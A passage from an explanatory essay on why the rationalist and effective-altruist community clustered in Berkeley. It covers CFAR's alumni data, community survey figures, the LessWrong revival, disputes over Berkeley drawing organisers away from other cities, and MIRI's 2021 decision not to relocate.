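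The gap is weak evidence that moving made people more effective. CFAR warned that the people most excited about rationality and effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good) might be more likely both to move and to end up doing important work. The two measures also overlap, because the first group included only people who credited CFAR with changing their path, and anyone inclined to do that would probably also credit it with their move.

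Local jobs widen the gap further. Of the 159, 15 had worked at or with the institute and 13 with CFAR or its associated summer camps. Many of those jobs were in Berkeley, so for some people the move was part of what CFAR counted as success. The comparison group also includes people who were put there only because they had written too little for CFAR to judge them. They made up about a quarter of all respondents and more than a third of the comparison group. If they also said little about where they had moved and why, 7% is too low.

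CFAR also profiled 22 of its highest-impact alumni. Of the 12 who worked on AI safety, all had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and eight had already made it a major focus. Benja Fallenstein, the research associate from Vienna, is an example. The institute had discussed hiring her full-time, but she could hardly bear the idea of leaving her doctorate. After a workshop in July 2013, she talked it through with a CFAR instructor, decided that the drawbacks could be fixed, and came to Berkeley to take the job at the institute.

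### Where the members live

Most effective altruists don't live near Berkeley. When the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed them in 2019, 9% lived in the Bay Area, 7% in London and 5% in New York. A year later, the figures were 6.3%, 5.6% and 4.9%. In the *EA Survey 2024*, London had the most respondents of any city, followed by four places in the United States, including the Bay Area. The pandemic may explain part of the fall in 2020, but it is a poor explanation for London's lead in 2024. The United States still had 34.4% of respondents, compared with Britain's 13.5%, so the American respondents must be spread over more cities.

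LessWrong's surveys are harder to compare from year to year because the number of respondents varied so much. *2022 Survey Results* reports 3,083 participants in 2016, about 300 in 2017, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. A change in the share living in Berkeley could easily be due to differences in who answered.

In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, mingyuan (2020), a LessWrong member who worked for the institute, used a count of group houses to estimate that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. Berkeley had about 30 rationalist group houses and San Francisco had eight. If each housed five people, and half the community lived in group houses, the total would be 380. The estimate is probably low, since nearly 300 people had bought tickets for the community's winter solstice celebration in 2019.

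If all of the roughly 65 people who moved because of CFAR had stayed, they would have made up about a sixth of the 400. That is a large share for one small charity, but it does not account for most of the community.

Berkeley's importance came more from its organisations than from the number of rationalists there. Mingyuan and Oliver Habryka, who helped revive LessWrong, had each worked at four rationalist or effective altruist organisations, and mingyuan thought people could change jobs so easily only because there were so many rationalists in the area.

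### Organisations that came for other reasons

Employers other than the institute and CFAR also attracted people. GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists, came to the Bay Area in 2016 and went back to Britain in 2019. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. OpenAI and Anthropic both had offices in San Francisco.

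There is no sign that GiveWell moved to the Bay Area to be near the institute. It settled on the other side of the bay, where effective altruists formed a separate but overlapping group with fewer rationalists. Russell had taught at Berkeley long before the institute arrived, so the university could have had his centre even if the institute had stayed in Atlanta. But organisations with separate origins soon began to share people. The 22 alumni CFAR profiled included staff at Russell's centre, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy.

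These arrivals explain why the Bay Area kept growing as a hub better than they explain why the hub was in Berkeley. The institute was in Berkeley by 2011, before any of them, and GiveWell and the AI companies would have been a reason to live in San Francisco. Vaniver, another of the people who revived LessWrong, replied to mingyuan that if the institute had always been in Oxford, the Bay Area would still have had a rationalist community, but perhaps one centred on San Francisco. He thought Boston, Seattle and New York might have had stronger groups, because fewer of their members would have left.

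Habryka thought the hub mattered much more, and suspected that without Berkeley there would hardly be a rationalist community. mingyuan was unsure, since local groups had done well early on and might have become more important without a large hub.

### The revival of LessWrong

LessWrong declined in the mid-2010s, and a new team rebuilt it as LessWrong 2.0. For mingyuan, the rebuilding was an example of what living close together makes possible. Habryka had said he probably would not have started the project without knowing Vaniver socially, and mingyuan believed both men had first moved to the Bay Area because the institute and CFAR were there.

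Vaniver replied that he had laid the groundwork while living in Austin, Texas. He suspected that living away from the hub was a large part of why he still cared about the website. If he had lived in Berkeley, he might have thought its decline was sad and gone to parties instead. He did need to meet people in person, but he did that by flying in for CFAR reunions and solstice celebrations.

The rest of Vaniver's account gives more support to mingyuan's argument. He moved to the Bay Area in October 2016 to work for the institute, and would have moved only for an organisation like it. He thought Habryka had committed to the project a few months later at a New Year's party, which he remembered as an 80,000 Hours party. Living in the same city as the other people whose support they needed made it easy to meet them, though Vaniver was unsure whether video calls would have worked as well. They had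 arranged most of their meetings with Yudkowsky in advance and had not relied on running into him.

The institute brought Vaniver to the Bay Area, and CFAR's events had kept him in touch before that. It is less clear that the project needed everyone to live there. The idea survived in Austin, and the move seems to have made it faster and easier to carry out. The party complicates this a little more, because the host had only just arrived and has since left.

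### Did Berkeley drain other cities?

Evan Gaensbauer, who ran rationalist events in Vancouver, collected complaints about organisers leaving their local groups for Berkeley in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018). He argued that Berkeley recruited the best people from other cities faster than those cities could replace them. In Melbourne, which he ranked second only to the Bay Area, a generation of rationalists had left at about the same time. In Seattle, he said, things went well until AI safety became mainstream and money began to flow into Berkeley's organisations.

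Vancouver lost fewer people, because Canadians find it hard to settle in the United States, but the Bay Area's pull still did harm there. Some of Gaensbauer's friends spent several months in the Bay Area in 2013 and came home enthusiastic. Others then went to CFAR workshops. Back in Vancouver, they became depressed and decided they could not build anything as good there.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist writer in New York, had stopped trying to build a local community because he did not know how to keep it from being "raided and destroyed by Berkeley". He wrote that people kept trying to recruit him and his wife, most recently the day before.

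Another New Yorker, by contrast, came home from a CFAR workshop determined to improve the city's Tuesday meetings, and within months the group had new members and a second place to meet. Several of his closest friends, including his wife, had moved to New York from the Bay Area, and he asked whether people in the Bay Area should complain about New York. The founder of Seattle's reading group also objected to Gaensbauer's account, in which Berkeley had drained the group of members. A CFAR workshop in January 2015 had helped prompt the founder to start the group, which was still meeting even though the founder had left the city in late 2016.

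The cities Gaensbauer described in most detail had recovered or at least kept some activity going. By his own account, Vancouver was flourishing and Melbourne was doing well. He had heard of groups that collapsed completely but gave few details. The surveys cannot settle the question, because they count members and his complaint was mainly about organisers. A group may stop meeting if the two people who ran it leave, even if their departure has no visible effect on the city's share of survey respondents.

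He also warned that if Berkeley depended on other cities for recruits and exhausted their groups, it would eventually run out of people. Another commenter argued that a healthy movement should have more medium-sized hubs. Someone else answered that it was normal to have one or two large hubs and many small groups, and that effective altruism's hubs were fairly even in size anyway.

Many who moved did not find what they had hoped for. One commenter told Gaensbauer that the slump after a CFAR workshop "happens *in Berkeley* too", and that the thriving community he imagined existed only at the workshops. A defender of CFAR answered that any good workshop or summer camp makes people close for a few days and then sends them home. A former resident advised people not to move to the area. This person had lived there for several years without ever feeling part of the local community, and could not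 earn a decent living in Berkeley without a computer science degree.

Berkeley's residents also struggled to pay for a place to meet. The organiser of REACH, a community space in the city, asked the Centre for Effective Altruism for a grant, but it chose to fund groups with clearer track records. One sympathiser thought the locals should pay for the space themselves. Such complaints come from people with a reason to write, so they can't show how common loneliness was. They suggest that people moved to Berkeley for its jobs and reputation as much as for the life they found there.

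### The search for another home, 2020 to 2021

People had been telling the rationalists to leave Berkeley for almost as long as they had lived there but, according to *The rationalist community's location problem* (mingyuan, 2020), nobody agreed on where to go. Several hundred people had jobs, leases, schools and friends in the area, and few wanted to leave unless the others did. The pandemic weakened these ties because people could work from anywhere and could not see their friends, and most of the group houses mingyuan knew had moved or dissolved.

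One commenter suggested copying the Free State Project, in which 20,000 libertarians promised to move to the same state once enough of them had signed up. The rationalists could vote on a city and sign a similar contract, perhaps with a threshold of 50. The commenter found the project really interesting but was "probably" too tied to a group house to take part.

The institute was also debating internally whether to leave. In 2020 it was "very seriously considering" a move, most likely to Canada, and by November its main options were the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire. Its staff weighed the cost of living, air quality, the reliability of the electricity supply, the quality of government and the small chance of disasters such as political violence or a nuclear attack. They also worried about culture, since people tend to copy the habits of those around them.

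In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, the institute's communications lead, announced in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that the institute would very probably move. It wanted somewhere its researchers could "think unusually clearly and well", ideally a campus of at least 20 acres that was quiet and close to nature but within driving distance of a city. After hundreds of hours of searching, it had two favourites. Bellingham, in Washington state, had 90,000 people and homes at about 40% of Berkeley's price per square foot. Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson, was a little over an hour by train from New York City. The institute also liked Austin, Reno and the part of New Hampshire nearest Boston, but had not found a suitable campus in any of them.

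The main objection was that too few people would follow. When mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could think of only five who might go with the institute to rural New Hampshire. mingyuan also feared that a remote campus would trap its staff. In the Bay Area, a programmer who left the institute could find another well-paid job without losing friends or moving house, but a small town would have nothing for rationalists except the institute. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, thought moving to Bellingham or Peekskill would seriously hamper hiring, especially of people whose partners also needed work.

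On 28 June 2021 Blake Borgeson, a board member who had led the search, announced that the institute would stay unless it found a new reason to leave. The institute had become less sure of its research strategy at the end of 2020, and did not want to make an expensive move based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years. Its favourite alternatives had also lost some appeal. Bellingham seemed too isolated and its winters too dark, and the area around Peekskill has some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

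The institute stayed because moving was costly and it had not found a clearly better place. Many of the people around it stayed for the same reasons. One member of the LessWrong team was open to leaving but would "massively prefer" to go with CFAR and the institute. mingyuan disliked the Bay Area and would have moved everyone to Oxford if given a magic wand, but still recommended staying. People can remain in a hub even if they would rather live elsewhere, because each person's decision depends on everyone else's.

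In 2005 the institute had been small enough to move across the country without this problem. 80,000 Hours was able to leave the Bay Area in 2019 partly because Britain already had a large community of effective altruists, while a forest near Bellingham had no comparable community.

By 2020 the hub could probably have survived without the institute. Vaniver expected more than three-quarters of the local community to stay or come back. He thought the community would carry on even if the institute moved to Boston, because OpenAI would not follow and Open Philanthropy probably would not either. He was more worried that the Bay Area would slowly become less pleasant to live in, and that the rationalists would have missed their best chance to leave together.

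### Berkeley in 2026

Berkeley's AI safety groups are now close together in the city centre. The Guardian has described several of them working at 2150 Shattuck Avenue. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, has a fellowship in 2026, as the institute did earlier when it housed its Visiting Fellows.

The rationalists also have a campus in Berkeley, called Lighthaven. In *Public hands*, Thornton (2026) describes going there one Monday evening and finding people with soft hands and craft drinks "having a really good time in the world they have created for themselves". The sketch is hostile, and Thornton had gone for what a friend called anthropology, but it shows that people still gather there in person. One of the people behind LessWrong had once expected the website to achieve much of what mattered, but later came to think that a campus where people could talk face to face was important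 too.

The institute's own location is harder to establish because its latest known address is the San Francisco mailbox. When it decided in 2021 to stay, it also planned to rely less on its Berkeley base over the following year and expected some staff to live and work elsewhere.
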